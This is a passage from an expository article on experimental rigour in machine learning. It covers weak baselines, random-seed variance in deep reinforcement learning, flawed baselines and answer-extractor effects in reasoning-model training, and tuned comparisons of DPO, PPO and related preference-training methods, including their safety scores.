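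An MLP can in principle learn a dot product, but Rendle and colleagues found that it was less accurate than the true dot product on artificial data whose scores came from a dot product plus noise. With embeddings of 128 numbers and 128,000 users, the MLP's error was still more than 0.02 higher, and they consider a difference of 0.01 very significant. The dot product also allows fast search through millions of items, and they knew of no equivalent for an MLP.

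*Rethinking Neural vs. Matrix-Factorization Collaborative Filtering* (Xu, Ruan and colleagues, 2021), a theoretical reply, found that very large versions of the two models can represent similar functions but generalize differently depending on the setting. The original evidence still fails, but this finding is a reason not to treat results on two datasets as a general law about dot products.

### Has practice changed?

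*Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* (Jannach, 2022) found that no algorithm was consistently best across datasets and metrics, and that no neural model came first on any accuracy measure. The datasets were modest in size, so the results may not hold for companies with billions of records.

Shehzad and colleagues' 2025 study of intent-aware networks found much the same problems as the earlier studies. They could run the code for 5 of 13 recent papers from leading conferences and journals (38%), almost the same share as in 2019. Each of the five networks did worse than at least one traditional method. KGIN's developers had set the embedding size of every method to 64 "for a fair comparison", although the best value can differ between methods, as with the optimizers. The test set of one KGIN dataset also contained training examples for 17,290 of 23,566 users.

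This is weaker evidence about current habits than it looks, because DGCF came out in 2020 and KGIN in 2021, when the warnings were still new, and five papers are a small sample. The study also shares two authors with the 2019 and 2021 studies, although work by Rendle's teams at Google independently supports the same diagnosis. Some researchers are now building common test frameworks, such as *Eval4DiRec* (2026) for recommenders based on diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise.

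### How common weak baselines are elsewhere

The best count of weak baselines comes from a field far from recommendation, the study of partial differential equations that describe how fluids move. Standard numerical solvers compute approximate solutions to these equations, and many papers report that a neural network does this faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard solver on fluid-related equations, and judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline.

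They applied two rules. The first requires comparing methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver also runs faster when it is allowed to be less accurate. The second requires comparing against an efficient solver for the equation in question. By their count, 25 articles, about a third, clearly broke the second rule by choosing a poor baseline method. The other 35 that failed did so only because they compared speeds at unequal accuracy.

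McGreivy and Hakim then reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In seven, the standard solver beat the neural network. One speedup fell from about 1,000 times to 7, and a method reported as 24 times faster was actually 10 times slower. They had mostly picked highly cited articles on simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The 79% figure depends on the judgment of two specialists, covers only articles available by April 2023, and leaves out other areas of physics. But they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure, so the figure is more likely to be too low than too high for the articles they reviewed.

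### Rules for a baseline set

A set of baselines should include at least three kinds of method.

- *The strongest old method.* This shows whether anyone should switch to the new one. Researchers should look for it in every family of methods, including those that few people still cite, and try several candidates if there is no clear leader. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that papers explain how they chose their baselines, and that researchers who can't tell which method is strongest ask a specialist in the field.
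- *The simplest method that could work.* TopPopular needs no tuning and takes minutes to program. If it comes close to the best score, as it did on Epinions, the dataset can't show much about personalized recommendation. A complex method that loses to it may also have a bug.
- *The new method with its novel part removed.* This shows whether the new idea is responsible for the gain. Everything else stays in place, including the data processing and the loss, but the reduced method needs its own tuning, because settings chosen for the full version may not suit it. Matrix factorization played this role for Neural Collaborative Filtering.

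Researchers should tune every hyperparameter separately for each baseline, even those that look like part of the common set-up, such as embedding size. If the budget can't cover a full search for every candidate, they can use a short search to eliminate the weakest, as long as they report which methods they dropped and how many trials each received.

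## Separating a method's effect from chance and code: deep reinforcement learning

Even with strong baselines and equal tuning, one method can beat another because its runs were lucky or its code was better. Both problems are severe in deep reinforcement learning, where the agent's actions determine the data it learns from, so a small difference early in training can grow.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards. Its policy, here a neural network, chooses the actions. Training tries to raise the expected return, the total reward over an episode:

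return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r_t is the reward at step t, and a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Papers usually report the plain total, averaged over many episodes. Much of this research uses simulated robots. In a task called Hopper, a single leg has to hop forward without falling over, and in HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged figure has to run.

### One algorithm, many scores

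Henderson and colleagues tested four algorithms, TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR, which adjust the policy network in the direction that should raise the return. TRPO and PPO also limit how much each update can change the policy. The team started from default settings, varied one thing at a time, and averaged five runs with different random seeds.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* tested the effect of chance by training TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, with identical settings but different random seeds, and averaging the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms. A t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016 when averaged over the whole of training. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups perform the same. There are 126 ways to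 divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some will look very different by chance. The experiment therefore shows that five seeds can produce a false difference, but not how often they do.

The choice of code mattered as much. The team ran three implementations of TRPO with the same network, and these are the returns with their standard errors:

| TRPO code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
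| Original | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |

The OpenAI code had the lowest return on HalfCheetah and the highest on Hopper. The programs differed partly in small technical choices, such as which optimizer trained the network that predicts future rewards.

Such choices can decide a comparison. PPO in the OpenAI code scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah, almost 2,000 points more than TRPO from the same library but only 262 more than the original TRPO code, which is less than the standard error of that difference (about 350). Most of PPO's apparent gain within the OpenAI library therefore came from a weak version of TRPO, even though taking both methods from one library seems fair. Henderson and colleagues recommend checking that a baseline's code reproduces the original code's results before comparing anything with it.

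The size of the network had an even larger effect. PPO's return on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61 when the team enlarged the policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300 units. TRPO's return rose slightly with the same change. PPO's return probably fell because its updates changed the larger network's policy about 33 times as much as the smaller one's. A lower learning rate or a tighter restriction on updates might have fixed this, but the team did not change those settings.

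A researcher who fixed the larger network for every method would have concluded that PPO can't learn to hop, which is why an equal-budget search is necessary. The study was not such a search, so it can't show which algorithm is best after tuning.

The ranking also changed with the task. DDPG had the highest return of the four on HalfCheetah (5,037) and the lowest on Hopper (1,632), so reporting only HalfCheetah would have made it look better than it was overall. On Swimmer, an agent can get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing instead of swimming. PPO averaged 107 and TRPO 214. Readers can't tell from the returns alone which agents are swimming, so the team advises researchers to show the learned behavior as well.

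### How many seeds to run

The papers that Henderson's team reviewed typically used five seeds or fewer. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) showed that so few seeds can produce a false positive. It compared two sets of five runs of the same DDPG code on HalfCheetah, each run with a different seed, and the test gave p = 0.031, which many journals would accept as significant.

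When two groups of runs come from the same algorithm, a test at the 5% level should find a false difference in about one comparison in 20. To measure the real rate, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one DDPG variant and repeatedly compared random groups of them. With five runs per group, a bootstrap test found a false difference about 10% of the time. Welch's t-test, which allows for groups with unequal spread, did so slightly more than 5% of the time. They recommend Welch's test with a threshold stricter than 5%. Researchers who test many tasks or methods need an even stricter threshold, because each extra comparison adds a chance of a false positive.

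Too few seeds can also hide a real difference. The probability that a test detects a difference of a given size is its power, and researchers can estimate it before running the full experiment. Colas's team compared two versions of DDPG, one of which explores by adding noise to its actions and the other by adding noise to the network's weights. In a pilot with five seeds each, the second version's average return was 1,382 points higher. The standard deviations between runs were 1,341 and 990. With N runs of each version, Welch's statistic is

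t = (difference in averages) / √(s₁²/N + s₂²/N).

For N = 5, the denominator is 745 and t is 1.85. A one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for an advantage of the second version, requires a t of about 1.88. If the true difference is 1,382, t will vary around 1.85 across repeated experiments and fall short of the threshold 51% of the time. With N = 10, the denominator falls to 527, t rises to 2.62, and the threshold drops to 1.74. The test then misses the difference only 19% of the time, which meets the common target of 80% power.

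A researcher who doesn't know in advance which version is better should use a two-sided test. With ten seeds, the same calculation then gives a 31% chance of missing the difference, and getting that chance below 20% takes 13 seeds.

These calculations depend on standard deviations from the pilot, which are unreliable when the pilot is small. In one of the team's simulations, the right number of seeds was 17, but a plausible underestimate of the standard deviation from five pilot runs would have given 7. Colas and colleagues therefore advise at least 20 pilot runs, and more final runs than the formula gives. The final test should use new runs, because adding seeds until a difference becomes significant makes false positives more likely.

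A confidence interval is more informative than a verdict of "significant" or "not significant". In the pilot, Welch's method gives a 95% interval of about −360 to 3,130 for the difference, so the data are compatible with both no advantage and a very large one. The team's bootstrap interval for the same ten runs was 795 to 2,692, which excluded zero and would have suggested far more certainty than so few runs can provide.

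The average can mislead when some runs fail. Suppose eight runs have returns of 200, 2,600, 2,700, 2,800, 2,900, 3,000, 3,000 and 3,200. Their mean is 2,550, which is lower than seven of the eight. The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest, which gives 2,850. It is a steadier measure of typical performance, but it hides the failure. Someone who can do only one training run would want to know that one in eight goes badly, so researchers should show the individual runs too.

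### Language models that learn to reason

Since early 2025, many researchers have used reinforcement learning to make language models better at solving mathematics problems. The model writes a solution, a program checks the final answer, and a correct answer earns a reward. GRPO, a common algorithm related to PPO, generates several solutions to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

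Chance affects these experiments during both training and evaluation. The training seed affects what the model learns. The evaluation seed affects the model's answers because language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) studied the second stage in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. The 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular test, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. They found that changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, could move scores by up to 15 points. Running one model on different computing clusters moved its AIME score by up to 8 points.

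They then rescored published models with the same software and hardware, choosing the best temperature for each model. The table shows some of the models that other groups had trained from DeepSeek's small R1-Distill model using reinforcement learning. The figures are the percentage of problems solved and the standard deviation across ten evaluation runs for AIME and three for OlympiadBench, a larger set of competition problems.

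| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, before further training | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 52.4 ± 0.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 51.8 ± 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 53.9 ± 1.5 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 56.5 ± 0.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 55.5 ± 1.1 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10–15%, which disappeared. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR made robust, significant improvements.

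That verdict is harsher than their table supports. The standard deviations describe single evaluation runs, and an average of ten runs is about three times as precise. FastCuRL's gains of 7.6 points on AIME 2024 and 4.7 on AIME 2025 each have a standard error of about 2. FastCuRL also scored higher than DeepScaleR on OlympiadBench. But these standard errors cover only the randomness in the model's answers to the same problems. With 30 problems per exam, a different exam could change the gap considerably, and most of these gains were smaller on the 2025 exam.

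Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 64.3% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and three models that other groups trained from it solved 76.5% to 79.4%. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version solved 82.9%. Hochlehnert's team took such results as evidence that instruction tuning remains superior, but all three of the other groups' models beat Alibaba's instruction-tuned version on AIME 2024.

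The team also found that supervised training on worked solutions gave larger and more general gains than reinforcement learning. But larger models wrote those solutions, so the supervised method had a stronger teacher. The team tuned how each finished model generated its answers but did not retrain any models. Their results can refute a claim about a particular model, but they can't rank the training methods.

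### Baselines that scored too low

In their 2025 essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the developer's official figure or with the results of Hochlehnert's team. Most of the papers reported a score for the untrained model that was much too low. In several cases, the trained model scored below the official figure for the model it started from. The likely causes included unsuitable temperatures, limits on answer length, and programs that failed to recognize correct answers.

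One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 28.8 (29.1 in a later version). The paper's starting score was about 49%, but Hochlehnert's team measured 64.3%. From that higher baseline, the gain from random rewards would be only about 6 points.

But this calculation takes the two scores from different evaluations. If the better evaluation also raised the trained model's score by 15 points, the gain would stay the same. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and ran no models, so their essay shows that the evidence for these gains was unreliable, not that the gains were absent. They ask researchers to release their trained models and individual answers, which would let others score both models the same way.

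*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that the team's results hold across several prompts. It also reports that filling the prompt with meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as training with random rewards had. This supports the essay's broader point, because a gain that is so easy to get without training is weak evidence that training taught the model to reason.

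Random rewards could also have a real effect, even though on average they should favor no answer over any other. GRPO, like PPO, cuts off updates that would change the policy too much, and *Spurious Rewards* argues that this clipping creates a bias toward whatever the model already tended to do. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem, a choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted toward the option that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older algorithm, behaved as expected. A researcher who tried only GRPO could mistake a bias in the algorithm for a general fact about learning from rewards.

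The effect also depends on the model. Random and incorrect rewards that helped Qwen often did not help other model families, such as Llama 3. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, attribute such conflicting findings to differences in how well models' existing abilities fit the task. A result from one model family is therefore a poor basis for a claim about a training method.

### Better answers or better formatting

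Mathematics models usually learn to put the final answer in a box, using a formatting command. Evaluation code uses an answer extractor to find the answer in the model's text, and many extractors look in the box, so a model that learns to use the box can score higher without solving more problems.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), another paper that Chandak's team examined, tested the effect of formatting by rewarding only the correct format. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 by about 29 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it further when the training example was well chosen, so formatting explained much of the gain but not all.

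Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the effect in models that other groups had already trained. In one test, a base model and its trained successor answered 500 multiple-choice science questions. On one of them, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put the letter B in a box. Scoring the same 1,000 answers with different extractors gave very different gains:

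| Extractor | Gain from training, in points |
|---|---|
| Reads only the box | 30.6 |
| Lyu's own, reads the box or a stated answer | 9.8 |
| Qwen's, reads the box, then letters in the text | 1.0 |
| OpenAI's, looks for a line starting "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Lyu repeated this with four pairs of models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with extractors from public code and 4.0 with Lyu's, so 82% of the apparent gain came from formatting. When language models read a sample of the answers instead, with no labels showing which model had written them, the share from formatting was 77%.

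The 82% does not apply to published results, because Lyu used new prompts and applied some extractors to tests for which their developers don't use them. In a larger pair of models, with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, formatting accounted for only about 2% of the gain, partly because the base model already boxed its answers when asked to. The check is still easy to run, since it only requires scoring the stored answers again with a second extractor, without retraining either model.

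A stricter test gives the base model the same chance to adapt to the benchmark. In a 2026 experiment cited by Lyu, Wang and Heckel used reinforcement learning to adapt every model to the benchmark's format and type of question before comparing them. The gap between trained models and their base models largely disappeared.

### Luck in the training run

Scoring one trained model many times can't show whether another training run would produce a model as good. Because training is expensive, researchers often repeat it only a few times, if at all. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) ran its main comparison with one training seed, then repeated it on two models with three training seeds. It also separately rescored the original models with three evaluation seeds. The method's advantage held up in both checks.

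Three training runs can establish a large gain but not a small one. In *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a modified GRPO beat standard GRPO by 2.23 points on grade-school problems, with a 95% interval of 0.54 to 3.92. On a harder set, the gain was 0.67 points. The paper acknowledges that three seeds give too little power for most of its comparisons.

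Pairing the seeds can help. If two methods start from the same weights and see the data in the same order, some of the luck affects both and cancels out in the difference. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared GRPO with a new method, VEPO, using the same three seeds for each. On the smaller of two models, VEPO was ahead by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. The standard error of the average gain is 0.1 points when calculated from these paired differences, and more than four times as large when the runs are treated as unrelated. Pairing works less well when two methods soon begin to generate different training data, and three pairs are still a small sample.

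In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), a study of agents that carry out tasks on websites, one GRPO set-up seemed to beat supervised training on 55 test episodes. But the episodes came from only 11 tasks, and the advantage was no longer convincing once the researchers allowed for similarities between episodes of the same task. When they retrained the set-up with six seeds, it averaged 49.7% success, and they concluded that the original result was "a lucky training seed".

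Finding no significant difference may only mean that the experiment was too small, so the researchers also tested whether the methods were equally good. They checked whether the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Four of the five strongest set-ups passed this test.

Other gains from reinforcement learning have persisted after researchers tuned the baseline. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simpler method that generates solutions, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. After a search over the simpler method's settings, GRPO still scored 8.4 to 10.9 points higher on three sets of training problems. Some solutions hit a length limit before reaching an answer, but GRPO led by at least 6 points whether the researchers counted all of these as wrong or all as right. Repeating the simpler method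 for several rounds made a stronger baseline and narrowed the gap on one set of problems from 10.9 points to 7.7.

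## Judging comparisons of preference-training methods

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* that papers on preference training commonly compare a tuned new method with a baseline at fixed default settings. Several teams have since tuned the main methods more evenly, but few of these teams measured safety.

### From preferences to a trained model

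Each item of preference data contains a prompt x and two answers, y_w, which a person or another model preferred, and y_l, which was rejected. Before using this data, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate good answers. The SFT model is the starting point for preference training and usually also the reference model π_ref, which the trained model π should not move too far from.

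The older approach first trains a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r(x, y). As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, it assumes that

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. The language model then generates its own answers, and PPO adjusts it to raise the average of

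r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model, which discourages it from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. The hyperparameter β sets the penalty's strength.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, pursues the same goal without a reward model. For any reward, the policy that maximizes the objective above is

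π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Both answers have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Putting the difference into the preference formula gives a loss that needs only the language model and the reference:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

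The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's grows relative to the same ratio under the reference. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference. For the expression inside the logarithm to reach 80%, the ratio must grow by a factor of 4 if β is 1, and by 4¹⁰, or about a million, if β is 0.1. Such factors are less extreme than they sound, because an answer's probability is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

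DPO takes less compute than PPO because it doesn't train a reward model or generate answers during training. But it learns only from the fixed answers in the data, while PPO gets feedback on the model's current answers.

Many variants of DPO change the loss:

- Length-normalized DPO (LN-DPO) divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length.
- SimPO also normalizes for length, but drops the reference model and requires the preferred answer to lead by a margin γ, a second hyperparameter.
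- ORPO drops the reference model too, compares the odds of the two answers instead of their probabilities, and adds this term to the SFT loss so that one training stage does both jobs.

### Eight losses under one procedure

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned DPO, SimPO, ORPO and five other methods that learn directly from preference pairs. They used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. For each method, they tried at least six values of β, mostly with three or four learning rates. The range of β differed between methods because the same value has different effects in different losses. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the best values ranged from 0.0003 to 1.

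On the easiest task, summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-4o compared 500 of each model's summaries with reference summaries. Seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of the comparisons, and the eighth, ASFT, won 87.2%. The SFT model won 35.6%, so preference training helped a great deal, but the choice among most of the methods made little difference.

The methods differed more on general instructions. The table gives length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges how often a model's answers beat reference answers. The last column gives the number of trials on the 8-billion-parameter model, according to the team's description of its grid.

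| Method | Type of loss | 3B, best | 8B, best | 8B, mean of top three | 8B, trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.43 | 26.82 | 26.16 | 18 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.24 | 28.18 | 27.07 | 18 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.56 | 27.65 | 26.99 | 7 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.67 | 28.25 | 25.67 | 24 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.36 | 23.15 | 22.52 | 28 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.33 | 23.21 | 22.51 | 36 |
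| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.62 | 23.19 | 22.75 | 24 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.63 | 20.82 | 20.26 | 24 |

On the smaller model, the methods scored within about a point of each other. On the larger one, the four pairwise methods scored close together and beat every pointwise method by at least 3.6 points. There was no consistent difference between methods that scored answers by their odds and methods that compared them with a reference model.

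A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so scores of 5 and 3 give the same loss as scores of 1 and −1. A pointwise loss has separate terms that push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected one's down, so it would keep pushing the 3 down even though the order is already right. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this uses up capacity the model needs for harder examples. In simulations with tiny networks, the gap between the two types of loss was clearest at intermediate network sizes, as their hypothesis predicts, but this doesn't prove that the same mechanism operates in language models.

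The pairwise advantage itself has better support. It also appeared on Mistral 7B, and on the 8B Llama model with a different judge, Kimi K2.5. On mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers, the 14B Qwen model averaged 31.5% to 32.8% with the four pairwise methods and 30.8% to 31.0% with the pointwise ones. There was no clear difference between the two types of method on the 7B Qwen model. The team also put the scoring rule from another method, AlphaPO, into both types of loss, so that only the type of loss differed. On the 14B model, the pairwise version scored 31.6% and the pointwise version 29.2%.

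The pointwise methods did worse even though they got somewhat more tuning. On the 8-billion-parameter model, they had 24 to 36 trials each, while the pairwise methods had 7 to 24. The search ranges are a bigger worry. Three of the four pointwise methods did best at the lowest learning rate in the grid, 3 × 10⁻⁷, so an even lower one might have helped them. DPO and IPO did best at the highest, 10⁻⁶, and might have gained from a higher one. The team also used AlpacaEval 2 both to judge configurations and to report results, which probably inflated the scores of all eight methods.

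ORPO is among the leaders because of changes the team made to it. In a separate experiment on the 8-billion-parameter model, the original one-stage version scored 14.8, compared with 23.4 for DPO. Moving SFT into a separate stage raised ORPO's score to 24.1. The team then added a β, which the original lacks, and tuning it added another 3.5 points in the main experiment. The tie is therefore between DPO and an improved ORPO. The original might also have scored higher with a wider search, because its best learning rate and preference-term weight were both the highest values tried.

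### Ties at the best setting

ORPO has the highest score on the 8-billion-parameter model, but the average of its three best configurations is the lowest of the four pairwise methods. A developer who can run the whole grid has a slight reason to choose ORPO, but one who can run only a few trials might do better with IPO or SimPO.

Comparing only the best scores can hide a large difference between methods. Suppose that method A scores 1.6, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.4 with four configurations, while method B scores 1.6, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Their best scores are equal after all four trials, but if the configurations are tried in random order, the expected best score after one trial is 1.5 for A and 1.0 for B. After two trials, it is 1.55 for A and 1.27 for B.

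Ahrabian and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern with DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO. They trained Phi-3 Medium on preferences about safety and helpfulness, then scored its answers to prompts from a different dataset with the OpenAssistant reward model. At their best settings, the three methods' average scores were within 0.05 points of each other, with DPO at 1.6. Across all the settings tested, LN-DPO and SimPO scored higher on average than DPO, and many DPO runs did not improve on the SFT model.

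Direct comparisons of answers show the same thing. When both methods used their best configuration, the reward model scored DPO's answer higher than SimPO's 47.5% of the time. When each used the configuration at the 75th percentile of its own runs, this fell to 44.3%. SimPO's best answers were also 23% shorter than DPO's. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU hours, and few users could run a search that large.

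It is less certain how much of this difference comes from the methods themselves, because an average over a grid depends on which settings the grid includes. DPO's values of β ran from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while SimPO's ran from 1.0 to 2.5 and its margins from 0.5 to 1.6. A wider range is likely to include more bad settings, as AdamW's broad search space did. Ahrabian's team started from values in earlier papers and widened the ranges until performance leveled off or became very erratic, which makes the ranges less arbitrary but not equal. SimPO also benefits from the tuning its inventors did to find its narrow range, as does a user who adopts that range.

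At the top of the table, the inequality was reversed. SimPO had 24 combinations of β and γ, compared with five values of β for DPO and six for LN-DPO, all crossed with the same learning rates and training lengths. Part of SimPO's 2.7% lead in the best score could therefore come from trying more settings. Best-of-k curves for each method would have separated this effect from differences in ease of tuning, although the curves would also depend on the ranges searched.

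### DPO against PPO

In the dispute over DPO and PPO, the neglected baseline was PPO, the older method. By 2024, DPO led many academic benchmarks, although developers had trained ChatGPT and Claude with PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that researchers had been running PPO badly. Results from their own first version of PPO support this. On introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset, a model with 34 billion parameters solved 38.6% before PPO and 18.0% after it. With larger batches and two other changes to the training procedure, the model solved 44.4% after PPO.

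After these improvements, PPO beat DPO on dialogue and code, and Xu's team concluded that PPO could surpass the other methods "in all cases". But the team tuned DPO less thoroughly. They fixed its learning rate at 10⁻⁶ and β at 0.1, and searched only over batch sizes. In an additional test, they tried β at 0.05 and 0.2 and found little change, but they did not test values below 0.05.

Later results suggest that lower values of β were worth trying. Gorbatovski's team found that the best β for DPO was 0.003 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about a thirtieth of Xu's value, but 0.1 with the smaller Qwen model on mathematics. Ahrabian and colleagues trained on a filtered version of one of Xu's datasets and found that lower values gave DPO higher scores but made its results more erratic. Neither finding shows how a better-tuned DPO would have done in Xu's experiments, which used different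 models.

PPO's advantage over DPO varied greatly with the task. On general dialogue, GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts and preferred PPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. Human judges also preferred PPO's answers more often, by 45% to 29%.

On the harder programming problems of CodeContests, the gap was enormous. PPO raised the pass rate from 15.2% to 22.4%, while DPO lowered it to zero and wrote mostly meaningless code. A score so far below the starting model's would normally suggest a faulty run. Xu and colleagues attribute it to DPO itself, and they have a theoretical argument for why DPO can go wrong. Suppose that the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each and never gives a third, and that the data contains one preference, for the first answer over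 the second. The DPO loss is then

log( 1 + (b/a)^β ),

where a and b are the trained model's probabilities for the first and second answers. It reaches its minimum whenever b is zero and a is not. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the unknown third answer 90% of the time satisfies it perfectly. PPO's penalty rules this out, because the reference model never gives the third answer. The example shows that DPO's loss permits such a result, not that training usually arrives there.

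On CodeContests, DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset, while PPO learned from test results for programs the model had just written. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the loss function from the benefit of fresh examples.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, controlled the data more tightly. They started every run from the same model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, and for each of five datasets they trained DPO and PPO's reward model on the same preferences. PPO's average score over 11 benchmarks in six categories was higher than DPO's on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean lead of 0.7. PPO's largest gain over DPO was in coding (2.9 points), but it scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. The team had picked most of the datasets because DPO did well on them, which makes PPO's lead more convincing.

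Using the same data and starting models does not guarantee equal tuning, and a lead of 0.7 points is small enough for tuning to matter. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO's results depended on tuning β. DPO also used less compute, so a user with a fixed amount of computing time could run more tuning trials with it. The choice of data had a larger effect than the choice of method. DPO's average score was 61.0 when trained on the best of the five datasets and 54.7 when trained on the worst.

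Gorbatovski's 2026 study tuned DPO much better but did not include PPO, and its conclusions cover only training on fixed preference pairs. Settling the dispute would require searching β and learning rates widely for both DPO and PPO, then comparing them at equal compute as well as equal data.

### Which of these results concern safety

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested summarization, general instruction following and mathematics. A tie on those tasks is no evidence that models trained with two different methods refuse dangerous requests equally often. Ahrabian's team trained on safety data, but the reward model gave each answer a single score for overall quality. An answer could score higher by being safer, more helpful or better written, so their results can't show which method made the model safest.

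The other two studies did measure safety. Ivison's team combined two tests into one score, where higher is better. ToxiGen tests for toxic statements about groups of people, and XSTest checks that a model refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones that resemble them. The model scored 91.8 before preference training.

| Dataset | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 |
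| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 |

The paper reports that PPO improved safety by 2.3 points on average compared with DPO. This advantage comes from Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes by visitors to a public website. On the other four datasets, PPO scored an average of 0.2 points lower than DPO. Training on Chatbot Arena made the model much less safe with both methods, probably because its voters tended to prefer more toxic answers. PPO reduced safety less, which might matter to a developer with unfiltered data, but one dataset can't establish a general advantage.

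Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Two evaluation models not used in training scored the answers. The table gives the percentage of safe answers and the helpfulness score relative to Beaver, a model released by the dataset's creators.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
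| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the general SFT model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after extra SFT on safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

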